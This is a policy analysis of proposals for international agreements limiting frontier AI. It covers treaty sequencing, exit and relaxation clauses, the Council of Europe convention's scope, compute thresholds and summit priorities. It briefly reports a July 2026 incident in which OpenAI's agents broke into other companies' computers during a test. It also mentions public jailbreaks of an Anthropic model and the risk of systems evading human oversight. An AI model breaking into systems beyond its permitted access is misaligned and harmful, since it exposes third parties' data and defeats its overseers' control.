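Belfield's plan, dated September 2024 and posted online in July 2025, starts with domestic law. Governments would require risk assessments before frontier training runs, then better security, then audits of data centres, and eventually permission to release a model. Safety institutes in allied countries would harmonise their tests, and their cooperation could grow into an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. On-site inspections would come late in the agency's development, as they did for the IAEA, which was founded in 1957 but whose model agreement on inspections was not ready until the early 1970s.

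A Secure Chips Agreement would operate alongside the agency. Members would give each advanced AI chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies. In the last phase, members would stop selling these chips to states that did not meet the agency's standards. The fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would build frontier AI. The project's final phase is agreements with adversaries.

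Belfield chose this order because each stage extends something that already existed when he wrote, such as US export controls on chips. One of these starting points has since weakened, because it relied partly on a US executive order that made developers report the largest training runs, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

The plan differs most from MIRI's on China. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of US allies and exclude China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the export controls and American fears of espionage. Scher and colleagues think an agreement without China would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

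Leaving a rival until last also gives it years to prepare for the worst outcome. Belfield acknowledges that an adversary that could not win the race might threaten sanctions, cyberattacks or military strikes. He replies that it would be harder for a project with many partners to plan a surprise attack in secret, and that such a project could reassure outsiders by sharing some of its risk assessments. That might calm a government that fears an attack, but it would do less for one that fears being left permanently behind.

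The two plans also treat old chips differently. Belfield worries little about stockpiles, since chips go out of date within years or even months and a company needs new ones to stay at the frontier. MIRI's draft requires governments to find old chips, because its purpose is to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, and outdated chips may be enough to exceed it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested three steps in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would first work inside AI companies, then the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and finally there would be global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). A company can admit evaluators without waiting for a rival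 or a government, and what they learn could help negotiators later. But a company can usually end a voluntary arrangement, and competitors that agree to slow down together may violate competition law.

| Proposal | First step | Left for later | Reason for the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's compute-cap treaty, 2023 | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; regulation above 10^21 | Enforcement agency; conditions for lifting the ban | Companies cannot stop racing by themselves |
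| CIGI framework convention, 2024 | Shared aims on benefits, risks and decisions | Up to nine protocols | One structure can cover all three aims |
| Villalobos and Maas, 2024 | Convention with an institution, verification and a timetable | Detailed duties, in protocols | Political will and technical certainty differ by issue |
| Belfield's four institutions, 2024 | Domestic rules and shared testing among allies | Withholding chips from outsiders; agreements with adversaries | Each stage builds on existing institutions |
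| Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty, 2025 | Audits above a threshold, with power to pause | Level of the threshold; better tests; tracking built into chips | Some audits are ready, while other tools need research |
| Scher and colleagues' MIRI draft, 2025 | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; monitoring above 10^22; research limits | Superintelligence; exact conditions for lifting limits | Limits must come before dangerous systems exist |
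| Amodei's three steps, 2026 | Outside evaluators inside companies | Industry coordination, then global cooperation | One company can take the first step alone |

### How treaties provide for their own end

An agreement that limits AI immediately also needs a way to loosen the limits, because most of its supporters hope to loosen them eventually. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) studies this problem, using a cap on training computation as the example. It describes relaxation conditions, which raise the cap when met, and termination conditions, which end the agreement. Finke expects a series of gradual increases in the cap.

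The analysis assumes that the NATO members and China have signed the agreement and that some non-signatories still have a modest ability to build frontier AI. It also assumes that signatories cannot switch off one another's chips, so a state would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

Finke surveyed eight treaty regimes and found that none had criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had served its purpose. Their exit provisions deal mainly with states that want to leave early. Some treaties had fixed or minimum terms. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited warships until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it for everyone with two years' notice, as Japan did. The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons had a term of 15 years. Its successor, New START, had a term of ten years and was extended for five more, during which Russia suspended its participation.

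Several of the eight agreements let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under such a clause in 2002. North Korea invoked the Non-Proliferation Treaty's clause in 2003, but many parties do not accept that its withdrawal was valid. The Biological Weapons Convention and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons contain similar clauses that no party has used. A state can leave the Paris Agreement or the ozone treaties with a year's notice after an initial three or four years. Only the United States has left the Paris Agreement, and no state has left the ozone treaties.

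The missing criteria are unsurprising, since nobody expected biological weapons or damage to the ozone layer to become harmless. A cap on AI training is meant to be temporary, but its drafters would have few precedents for such criteria.

The parties could also leave out an exit clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty without one, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Article 62 adds a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks it might apply if an outside state gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. That seems doubtful, because Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating an AI treaty would foresee this one.

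### What should loosen the limits

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. The first is accuracy, or how well the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to block it. The second is verifiability, or whether everyone can tell if the condition has been met. The third is how much sovereignty the condition leaves to each state, and the fourth is whether it has worked in earlier treaties.

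Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Finke assumes that the states that sign fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially. Accuracy then matters most because loosening the cap too early would be dangerous and loosening it too late would sacrifice growth. The ranking is based on argument, not a formal model. Governments that distrusted each other more than they feared AI might well put verifiability first.

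| Condition for loosening the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |
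| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

A fixed time limit on the cap is simple, but companies that expected the cap to expire could spend the last years preparing to train much larger systems. Counting incidents is also easy, and one database recorded 370 in 2025. But someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents deliberately, and a period with few incidents under the cap would provide little evidence about the larger systems it prevents. Making relaxation depend on a global project would give great influence to any state that had to join the project before the cap could be relaxed.

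"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, and it is the only condition that Finke rates high for accuracy. A council of experts might decide when there had been enough progress. Governments could also set a practical test, such as building a capable model that paid testers cannot trick into giving harmful answers. An experiment by the AI company Anthropic shows how hard it would be to design that test. In about 3,000 hours, no tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases, but when the company opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

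Finke recommends imposing the cap immediately and agreeing later on the conditions for relaxing it. The first agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions covering catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape human control. The parties would have to approve these conditions, because an organisation acting alone might choose ones that were too strict or too lax. If the parties could not agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

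This leaves open how accurate or verifiable the eventual conditions would be, so the table doesn't rate them. It also favors any state that wants the cap to end. If extending the agreement requires everyone's consent, that state can reject each proposed condition, refuse to extend and wait for the agreement to lapse. Finke mentions that a chosen group of signatories could decide instead, which would remove a single state's veto but might put off states outside the group. The MIRI draft instead has no end date, and its limits stay until the Executive Council agrees to change them, so a state that wants to keep them only has to withhold its consent.

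### How much notice a state should give

Finke would let a state withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The figure comes from a scenario in which an outside state obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Signatories need to be free of the cap before the outsider is ready. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt data centre is 12 months, but one company has built a frontier facility in about four, and Finke uses the shorter time. In a sample of 86 international agreements, roughly seven in ten had longer notice periods.

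The calculation assumes a cap so high that reaching it takes a whole frontier data centre. About a thousand H100s, again running at 40 per cent of full speed, could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month. A state might install that many chips in an existing building, and by Finke's reasoning four months would then be too long.

Miotti proposes six months' notice of withdrawal and the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues proposes 12, because they address different dangers. Finke wants signatories to be able to respond to an outsider that is catching up. The MIRI draft addresses the danger from the departing state itself, which would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters during the notice period. That state could not then race anyone, so it would gain little by leaving.

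### Would states sign, and would limits come in time?

Countries may refuse to sign a treaty that begins with strict limits. Scher and colleagues admit that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop, but argue that leaders who understood the danger would act, since even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is far above the risks governments accept elsewhere. Governments that doubt this danger might still want a halt to prevent mass unemployment or a destabilising arms race. Once the two powers had joined, they could attract other countries with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and press the rest with sanctions.

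The first reply depends on a change of mind that has not happened. After the July 2026 break-in, the two governments announced only "joint guardrails" and published no terms. The draft also gives states reasons to stay out. It authorises cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on facilities being used to build superintelligence, including those of states that never signed. Parties outside the Executive Council could recommend amendments but not vote on them.

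In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe a more practical possible path in six stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and notify each other before major training runs. They would wait until the third stage to negotiate the ban and test ways of verifying it, and the full agreement would take effect in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence. Governments seem more likely to accept this path, but it gives up the advantage of having limits from the first day.

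The main objection to a proposal that starts with a framework convention is that the limits may arrive too late. The ozone treaties moved quickly by diplomatic standards, yet almost four years passed between the signing of the convention in March 1985 and the protocol's entry into force in January 1989. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it would fall about sixtyfold in that time. Dangerous AI projects could therefore become smaller and easier to hide during a delay, whereas CFC factories did not become harder to find.

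Villalobos and Maas propose a timetable and an early institution, which would shorten the delay if governments kept to the dates. Belfield accepts that the institutions he proposes may take years or decades to set up, but he argues that governments need not commit to the later ones yet, because stronger chip controls would preserve the option of creating them later.

In the most direct reply, Finke suggests that an AI agreement could reverse the order of the ozone treaties by starting with the restrictions and postponing only the conditions for relaxing them. This would keep the restrictions from coming too late, but only for states already willing to accept a cap. The five-year term and the right to withdraw might persuade some hesitant governments to join by reducing their risk.

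Supporters of limits and supporters of gradual steps largely agree on only one early measure, tracking AI chips. Miotti would have states report where their chips are, Belfield would start with a registry, and Scholefield and colleagues want companies to report sales and purchases. Scher and colleagues include tracking in their first stage. A registry would make a later limit faster to enforce without slowing anyone down in the meantime. Its effect on trust would depend on who ran it. Beijing would have little reason to welcome a registry that US allies had set up partly to keep chips out of China. It would have more reason to accept one that also showed it where the American chips were.

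## How wide should an agreement's scope be?

A chip registry restricts nobody, so governments could set one up before deciding whom a later limit on development would bind. They would have to decide that before agreeing to the limit itself. If the scope is too narrow, dangerous work can move to whatever the agreement leaves out, but if it is too wide, the states that matter most may refuse to join, or may join only after weakening the duties.

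### The choices that fix scope

An agreement can regulate how developers build AI systems, how people use them, or both. A rule on use might stop courts from letting AI decide prison sentences, while a rule on development might require approval before a large training run. Governments that host the leading developers gain from an agreement confined to use, because their companies can keep building. Countries without frontier developers can already regulate use at home but have no control over a training run abroad, so a rule on development offers them something they cannot get alone. Some of these countries may still oppose it because they fear it would keep advanced AI in a few hands.

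Drafters also have to decide whether to cover companies or only public bodies. Rules for public bodies can protect people from their own governments, for example in policing and welfare, but they have little effect on frontier AI development because private companies do most of it. Companies gain from being left out, as do governments that have not yet settled their own AI laws. Governments that already regulate companies strictly gain from including them, since the treaty would impose similar costs on those companies' foreign competitors.

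Excluding military systems suits states with advanced armed forces and secrets to protect. Their weaker neighbours would usually prefer to include them.

A treaty that covers all AI has to suit both spam filters and frontier models, which pushes drafters toward general principles. If it covers only models above a threshold, they can impose strict duties on a few developers and none on everyone else. A high threshold benefits small companies and most states. The burden falls on the largest developers, although they may also benefit if the rules hold back a rival close behind them.

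Finally, a small group of states can usually agree on more than a group of a hundred can. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes this as a trade-off between depth (how precise and demanding the duties are) and breadth (how many states might sign). States outside the agreement gain if they can keep building while members hold back, but they lose if members write rules that later restrict outsiders' access to chips. The choice of members also depends on the threshold. If only companies in two countries can exceed it, an agreement between those two countries covers every relevant company until companies elsewhere can exceed it too.

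### The Council of Europe: who negotiated, and with what mandate

The negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI convention faced all of these choices. According to Hoxtell, the Council set up a committee in 2019 to study whether AI needed a legal framework. The more than 200 participants in its 2021 consultation broadly supported a binding treaty but disagreed over whether to regulate companies directly. Tech Policy Press' *Time for an International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the first round of work nevertheless ended with a recommendation to cover both public and private actors.

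A second committee began drafting in 2022, with instructions to produce a treaty based on the Council's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law and "conducive to innovation", according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024). This mandate already narrowed the scope, since the treaty would not expressly regulate the AI market. The Council's founding statute also excludes national defence from its work. Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues that the treaty's scope can be understood only in the context of the organisation that produced it.

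Only the Council of Europe's member states could vote, but the Council had opened the talks to other states that shared its values and aims. Eleven took part: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. China was not among them. Sixty-eight representatives of industry and civil society attended as observers.

Officials and other participants told Hoxtell that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. Because the EU was still writing its own AI Act, the Commission slowed the work until EU members gave it a formal mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiation began only in spring 2023.

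### The dispute over private companies

The United States wanted the treaty to cover public bodies only. According to Hoxtell, US negotiators did not want to promise more than they could deliver at home, because Congress had not decided how to regulate AI companies and the Biden administration could act only within existing law. They also thought that democracies could most easily agree on how governments should use AI.

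American industry groups wanted the same result for additional reasons. In SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), three trade associations urged Secretary of State Antony Blinken to reject binding rules for companies. They argued that American lawmakers should decide the matter, and that the leading companies had already made voluntary commitments to the White House. They also suspected European governments of using regulation to favour their own firms, noting that five of the six companies the EU had singled out under its Digital Markets Act were American.

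The talks reached a stalemate at a meeting on 23–26 January 2024. According to Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. They proposed letting each state opt in to covering its private sector. The EU proposed letting states opt out instead.

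Both systems would have let a government exempt its companies, but an opt-in would have exempted them by default. Under an opt-out, the government would have had to announce publicly that human-rights rules for AI did not apply to its companies, and opponents at home could have campaigned against the announcement.

Four of the five objecting governments had no vote, but they could still refuse to sign. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* explains that the treaty would have had less force and reach without the United States, Canada and Japan. Civil society groups, including those behind the open letter in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, wanted the treaty to cover the public and private sectors equally, with no blanket exemption for national security.

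The EU could compromise on the convention without weakening the rules for companies selling in Europe, because its officials expected that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the convention. Many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, preferred a less ambitious text with more signatories to a strict one with few.

### What the final text covers

Article 3 of the convention treats the public and private sectors differently. Each party "shall apply this Convention" to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, each party "shall address risks and impacts" in a way consistent with the convention's purpose. A party can do this by applying the convention's main chapters to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

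The second option demands little of governments. The Council of Europe says a government need not pass new laws and may use voluntary measures. A government could therefore present company pledges as compliance, including pledges much like the ones the American trade associations had cited as a reason to leave companies out. It would still have to report to the other parties within two years of joining, and they could question whether the pledges worked.

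By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed declarations on the private sector from only three signatories. Norway will apply the main chapters to companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The other signatories can wait until they ratify to make a declaration, and a party may change its declaration at any time.

A party also "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect national security, whether a government agency or a private contractor carries them out. Those activities must still comply with existing international law. The convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. It excludes national defence altogether, using wording from the Council's statute.

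The third provision, on research, matters most for frontier AI. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This would usually exempt a training run. Once a developer releases the system, its design and development should in principle comply too, but by then the system has already been built. It is also unclear from the text whether a model counts as made available if a company uses it only internally, for example to do AI research.

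The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents shows how uncertain the boundary is. It happened during a test, which suggests that the exemption applies, but a test that breaks into other companies' computers could expose private data and so fall under the convention. Even then, the convention would only require the state concerned to have suitable measures for managing such risks. Article 16 comes closest to setting a limit. It requires parties to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI, but the convention has no equivalent requirement for development.

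### What the compromise bought, and what it cost

All five governments that had threatened to stay out signed. The United States, Britain and Israel signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Uruguay also signed, but the other six non-member states that took part in the talks had not signed by late October 2026.

At that point the convention had 21 signatories: 15 member states of the Council, five non-member states, and the EU. Only the EU had ratified it. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification, so even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

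The compromise has won signatures but, so far, hardly any new obligations. The one party that has ratified the convention expected its own law to satisfy it anyway. If the United States never ratifies, the Europeans will have weakened the text partly to win a signature that commits it to very little. They could not have known this in early 2024, and nobody knows whether the five governments would have carried out their threat.

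The compromise left the convention without a common standard for companies. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text did not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Hoxtell expects the exemptions for most private activity and for national security to limit what the convention achieves, but also says the compromises make it easier for states to join and to adapt to new technology. Individual states can cover more by changing their declarations, but amending the convention is much harder because every party has to accept an amendment before it takes effect.

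A treaty limiting frontier development could not safely copy this bargain. The EU gave up common rules for companies because it had its own in the AI Act, which can govern the systems a company sells in Europe but cannot stop a training run in Texas or Shenzhen. To limit such a run, Europeans would need the country hosting it to accept duties that cover companies and research, the two areas where the convention is weakest.

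The convention also shows that wide participation can miss an important state. China did not take part, although states as small as Andorra and San Marino signed. After the convention enters into force, China could join only if every existing party agreed to invite it.

### The civilian-military division

The General Assembly resolution that created the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance similarly confines it to the non-military domain. Governments can therefore use the Dialogue to discuss a general-purpose model as a commercial product, but not an army's use of the same model to choose targets.

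That exclusion makes participation easier. Military powers can attend without having to defend their weapons programmes or explain how their armed forces use AI, and other governments can discuss safety and access without waiting for agreement on autonomous weapons. But it also leaves a gap, because the Geneva talks deal only with autonomous weapons, and a model that analyses intelligence or finds weaknesses in computer networks may not count as a weapon. The gap matters little legally for now, because the Dialogue cannot bind anyone. It would matter much more if governments later built a treaty on the Dialogue and kept its mandate.

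"Military" usually describes a purpose, and a frontier model can serve many purposes. The Council of Europe's convention covers a dual-use system insofar as its users intend it for something other than national security. This works tolerably for rules on use. If a hospital and an intelligence agency buy the same model, the hospital has to follow the rules, but the agency may not have to.

A military exemption works badly for a limit on training, because a developer can train a model first and find military uses for it later. A government could also evade the limit by moving the training run to a defence laboratory. Its rival would have to assume this was happening, since an exempt laboratory would presumably be closed to inspectors as well. The rival would then have a good reason to set up an exempt programme of its own, and the two states would be racing again, with less public information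 about what they were building.

Nuclear inspections already have an exemption for one military use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets states without nuclear weapons build nuclear-powered submarines, and the standard inspection agreement lets them withdraw the fuel from normal inspections. Few states have wanted such submarines, so the gap has stayed small. An exemption for military AI would be far larger, because every major power wants AI for its armed forces.

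Including military systems also has a serious drawback, because inspectors checking the size of a training run might learn what it was for, and a state might prefer no treaty to that risk. A possible compromise is to apply the limit to every large training run, whoever conducts it, but leave military use of permitted models outside the agreement. Inspectors would then need to know how much computation a defence laboratory used but not what its models did. Governments might still refuse, since the amount of computation reveals something about a military programme.

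### Compute thresholds, and how they age

A limit on every large training run needs a definition of "large", usually a compute threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites examples including the thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in President Biden's since-revoked executive order.

Computation appeals to lawyers because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an inspector can check it without judging what the model can do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends it as an indirect but practical and objective measure of risk that lets governments act early.

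Training methods may be improving faster than MIRI's draft estimates, which would make a fixed threshold outdated sooner. Like the draft, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a figure from 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) gives a central estimate of about sixfold. Over two years, the computation needed would fall ninefold at the first rate and about 36-fold at the second.

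To reach this figure, Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 test scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. They then described a model's capability as *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is the computation used in training, *k* is how much capability rises with more computation, and *b* is the quality of the training methods. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, and the average value of *k* was 0.168. A developer can therefore reach the same capability each year with about a sixth of the previous year's computation, because e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

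The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because Ho and colleagues could measure *k* in only three families of models, all from Meta, with four models in each. The estimated yearly fall was about fourfold using one family, fivefold using another, and twentyfold using the third. With statistical error included, the range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. When they looked at the models with the best training methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

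| Yearly fall in computation needed | Fall over two years | What a 10^25 FLOP system would then need | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (low end of Ho and colleagues) | None | 10^25 FLOP | Never |
| 3-fold (2024 estimate) | 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, central) | 36-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.6 years |
| 9-fold (Ho and colleagues, best methods) | 81-fold | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.1 years |
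| 50-fold (high end of Ho and colleagues) | 2,500-fold | 4 × 10^21 FLOP | 1.2 years |

At the central rate, a sixfold gain in efficiency each year, a developer that needs 10^25 FLOP today, the threshold in the EU AI Act, could build an equally capable system in two years with less than 3 per cent of that computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the gain in computation per dollar at about 1.3 times a year. Together, these gains would make the system about 60 times cheaper to train after two years, so many more organisations could afford it.

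These figures describe average performance on benchmarks, which may improve faster or more slowly than the ability to do a particular kind of harm. The method also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, and Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

Pistillo and Villalobos list four other ways developers can stay below a threshold, according to *Beyond Training* (2026): fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an existing model, and spending more computation on inference. Inference means running a finished model, and a developer can improve the results by letting the model work longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* compares existing regimes and finds that they all attach their duties to training, not inference. Fine-tuning is also hard to detect because it typically takes less than 1 per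 cent of the original training computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

The inference loophole has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that many techniques plateau, so a GPT-4-level model might gain little from 100,000 times more inference. It suggests that regulators could add a second, lower training threshold. But researchers keep finding ways past such plateaus, so a threshold based on today's techniques would also become outdated.

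Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover only the leading developers, it has to rise as they train larger models, or it will soon apply to many ordinary developers too. If it is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If a treaty sets a threshold without stating its purpose, the parties will have to argue about the direction later, when they will know which one favours their own companies.

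### Can drafters keep a threshold up to date?

The simplest reply is to make the threshold adjustable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points to the EU AI Act, which lets the Commission revise its threshold without putting a new law through Parliament. A treaty would need a similarly quick procedure. If every party had to accept each change, as in the Council of Europe's convention, a single government could keep an outdated threshold in place. The ozone treaties let their parties adjust limits on chemicals already covered without every party's acceptance, but these adjustments came every few years. Parties to an AI treaty would have to change a compute threshold about every eight months at the threefold rate, or every five months at the sixfold rate, to keep it within a factor of two of its original meaning. A technical body could work that quickly, but governments may not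 want to give it the power, because each reduction could bring in companies that the treaty didn't cover when they ratified it.

Capability tests could guide changes to the compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would use them this way, but rejects them as the main trigger for a pause because they cannot cover every risk. For instance, if a model trained with a tenth of the permitted computation could run a serious cyberattack, the parties could lower the limit for the next one. But this method always corrects the threshold late, because the dangerous model already exists by then.

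*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a trigger based on how fast AI is improving rather than how much computation a developer uses. It acknowledges that such a trigger is backward-looking and treats it as a minimum that every company should be willing to accept. The rate of improvement can be measured, but not reliably. When Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the speed of progress, their method usually detected it within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38 per cent of simulations where there was none. That false alarm rate might be tolerable if an alarm only led to closer inspection, but governments are unlikely to accept it as grounds for stopping every large training run. They would also need another test to decide which developers to stop.

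None of these replies stops the required computation from falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it falls threefold to sixtyfold a year, and warns that limits on computation would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. After about two and a half years at the sixfold rate, a single H100 could train a system that now takes 10^24 FLOP in less than ten months, although efficiency may not improve as fast at so small a scale. Lowering the threshold to match would mean monitoring individual chips.

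Limits on research, as in MIRI's draft, are the only response that addresses the cause, but they would extend the agreement from a few companies with large data centres to universities and individual researchers in any country. Research is also harder for inspectors to detect, because a better training method may fit in a short document, while a data centre can be found by its power supply. The Council of Europe's negotiators exempted research even from a treaty with no limits on development, so governments would have to change their position considerably to restrict it.

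An agreement between the few states that can exceed a high threshold may work at first, but without limits on research it may need more members every year. Each new member would have its own reasons for joining, and many would care more about access to AI than about its dangers.

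## Is safety treated as a secondary issue in multilateral talks?

States that care more about access to AI than about its dangers can already argue for those priorities at the AI summits and the United Nations, and safety has moved down the agenda in both. The summits began in 2023 as meetings on safety, but by 2026 they focused mainly on economic and social benefits. At the UN, safety comes first in the list of themes that the General Assembly approved, but the organisers of the first Dialogue put it third out of four. The lower position matters mainly if it leads to weaker commitments than states would otherwise have made.

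### How to tell what governments put first

An issue's place on the agenda is the most visible sign of its priority, but also the easiest to misread. Organisers may put a topic first because they think it is the most important, or because nobody will dispute it and the meeting will start well. A topic's share of the final text is a somewhat better sign, although drafters sometimes write several vague paragraphs because they cannot agree on one clear sentence.

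The verbs in an agreement are usually good evidence of how seriously governments take safety. If governments "commit" to publish test results by a certain date, anyone can check later whether they did, but if they only "note" or "recognise" the importance of testing, there is nothing to check. Money and institutions are better evidence, because a government has to take the money from something else, and an office with its own staff can keep working after ministers lose interest.

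Governments also use "safety" to mean very different things, including protecting children from chatbots and preventing discrimination. An agreement on frontier development depends on the narrower concern that the most capable systems could help people build weapons, escape human control or do other large-scale harm. A declaration can therefore mention safety often but barely address this concern.

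### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is almost entirely about frontier safety. Its signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and agreed to identify shared risks and develop policies to address them. The language was mild, with governments resolving to cooperate and encouraging developers to be open about their safety plans. But the Bletchley summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Britain and the United States announced national safety institutes.

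The Seoul summit of May 2024 covered more than safety but still produced the most specific safety promises of the series. Leaders of ten countries and the EU described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. Ministers from a larger group agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a frontier system's risks would be severe, for example if it could help someone make biological weapons or could evade human oversight. Sixteen companies went further and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

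The ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals on thresholds to discuss before the next summit, but the Paris statement of February 2025 contained none. The first of its six priorities was wider access to AI. Safety appeared in the second, alongside openness, inclusion, transparency and ethics. The signatories only "noted" the voluntary promises made in Seoul.

The two governments that refused to sign in Paris gave different reasons. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. Britain's public objection was that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security.

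In New Delhi in February 2026, governments organised their declaration around seven themes. One was secure and trusted AI, and most of the others concerned access, skills, science and growth. Leading developers also made milder promises than those made in Seoul. They agreed to share statistics on how people use AI and to improve their tests in more languages, which may be useful but does not restrict what they build.

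| Summit | Who signed, and who did not | Strongest promise on frontier safety | New bodies and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | To identify shared risks and cooperate on policy | International scientific report; safety institutes in Britain and the United States |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement; China attended but did not sign | Governments would work on thresholds; companies would stop if they could not keep risks below their own | Plans for a network of national safety institutes |
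| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China; the United States and Britain refused | Nothing new | A foundation for public-interest AI, starting with $400 million |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | Nothing new that limits development | Voluntary platforms for sharing AI applications and safety tools |

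By all these signs, frontier safety mattered less at the summits after Seoul. The reasons are less clear, because several things changed at once. Each host chose its meeting's theme, and France and India had their own reasons to emphasise investment and development. The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, which made it harder to agree on a precise text. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks before the Paris meeting, with a different policy from the administration that signed in Seoul.

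### What the UN Dialogue was for

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025, through resolution 79/325, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The resolution names seven themes. The UN's consultation form lists "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" first and capacity-building second, as reproduced in OECD (2026), a submission by the organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

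The Dialogue's stated purpose, however, suggests that safety is secondary. Governments are to discuss AI governance "with a view to" helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and closing digital divides, according to the wording quoted in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Development is therefore the aim, and safety is one of the topics governments discuss in pursuing it, so safety can be secondary as a means to development even if it is first on the list of topics.

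The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, condensed the seven themes into four, in this order: the opportunities and wider effects of AI, the divides between countries, safety, and human rights. They had already put opportunities and divides first in a draft while the UN was still asking for submissions (IISD, *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*), so the order did not come from the consultation's results.

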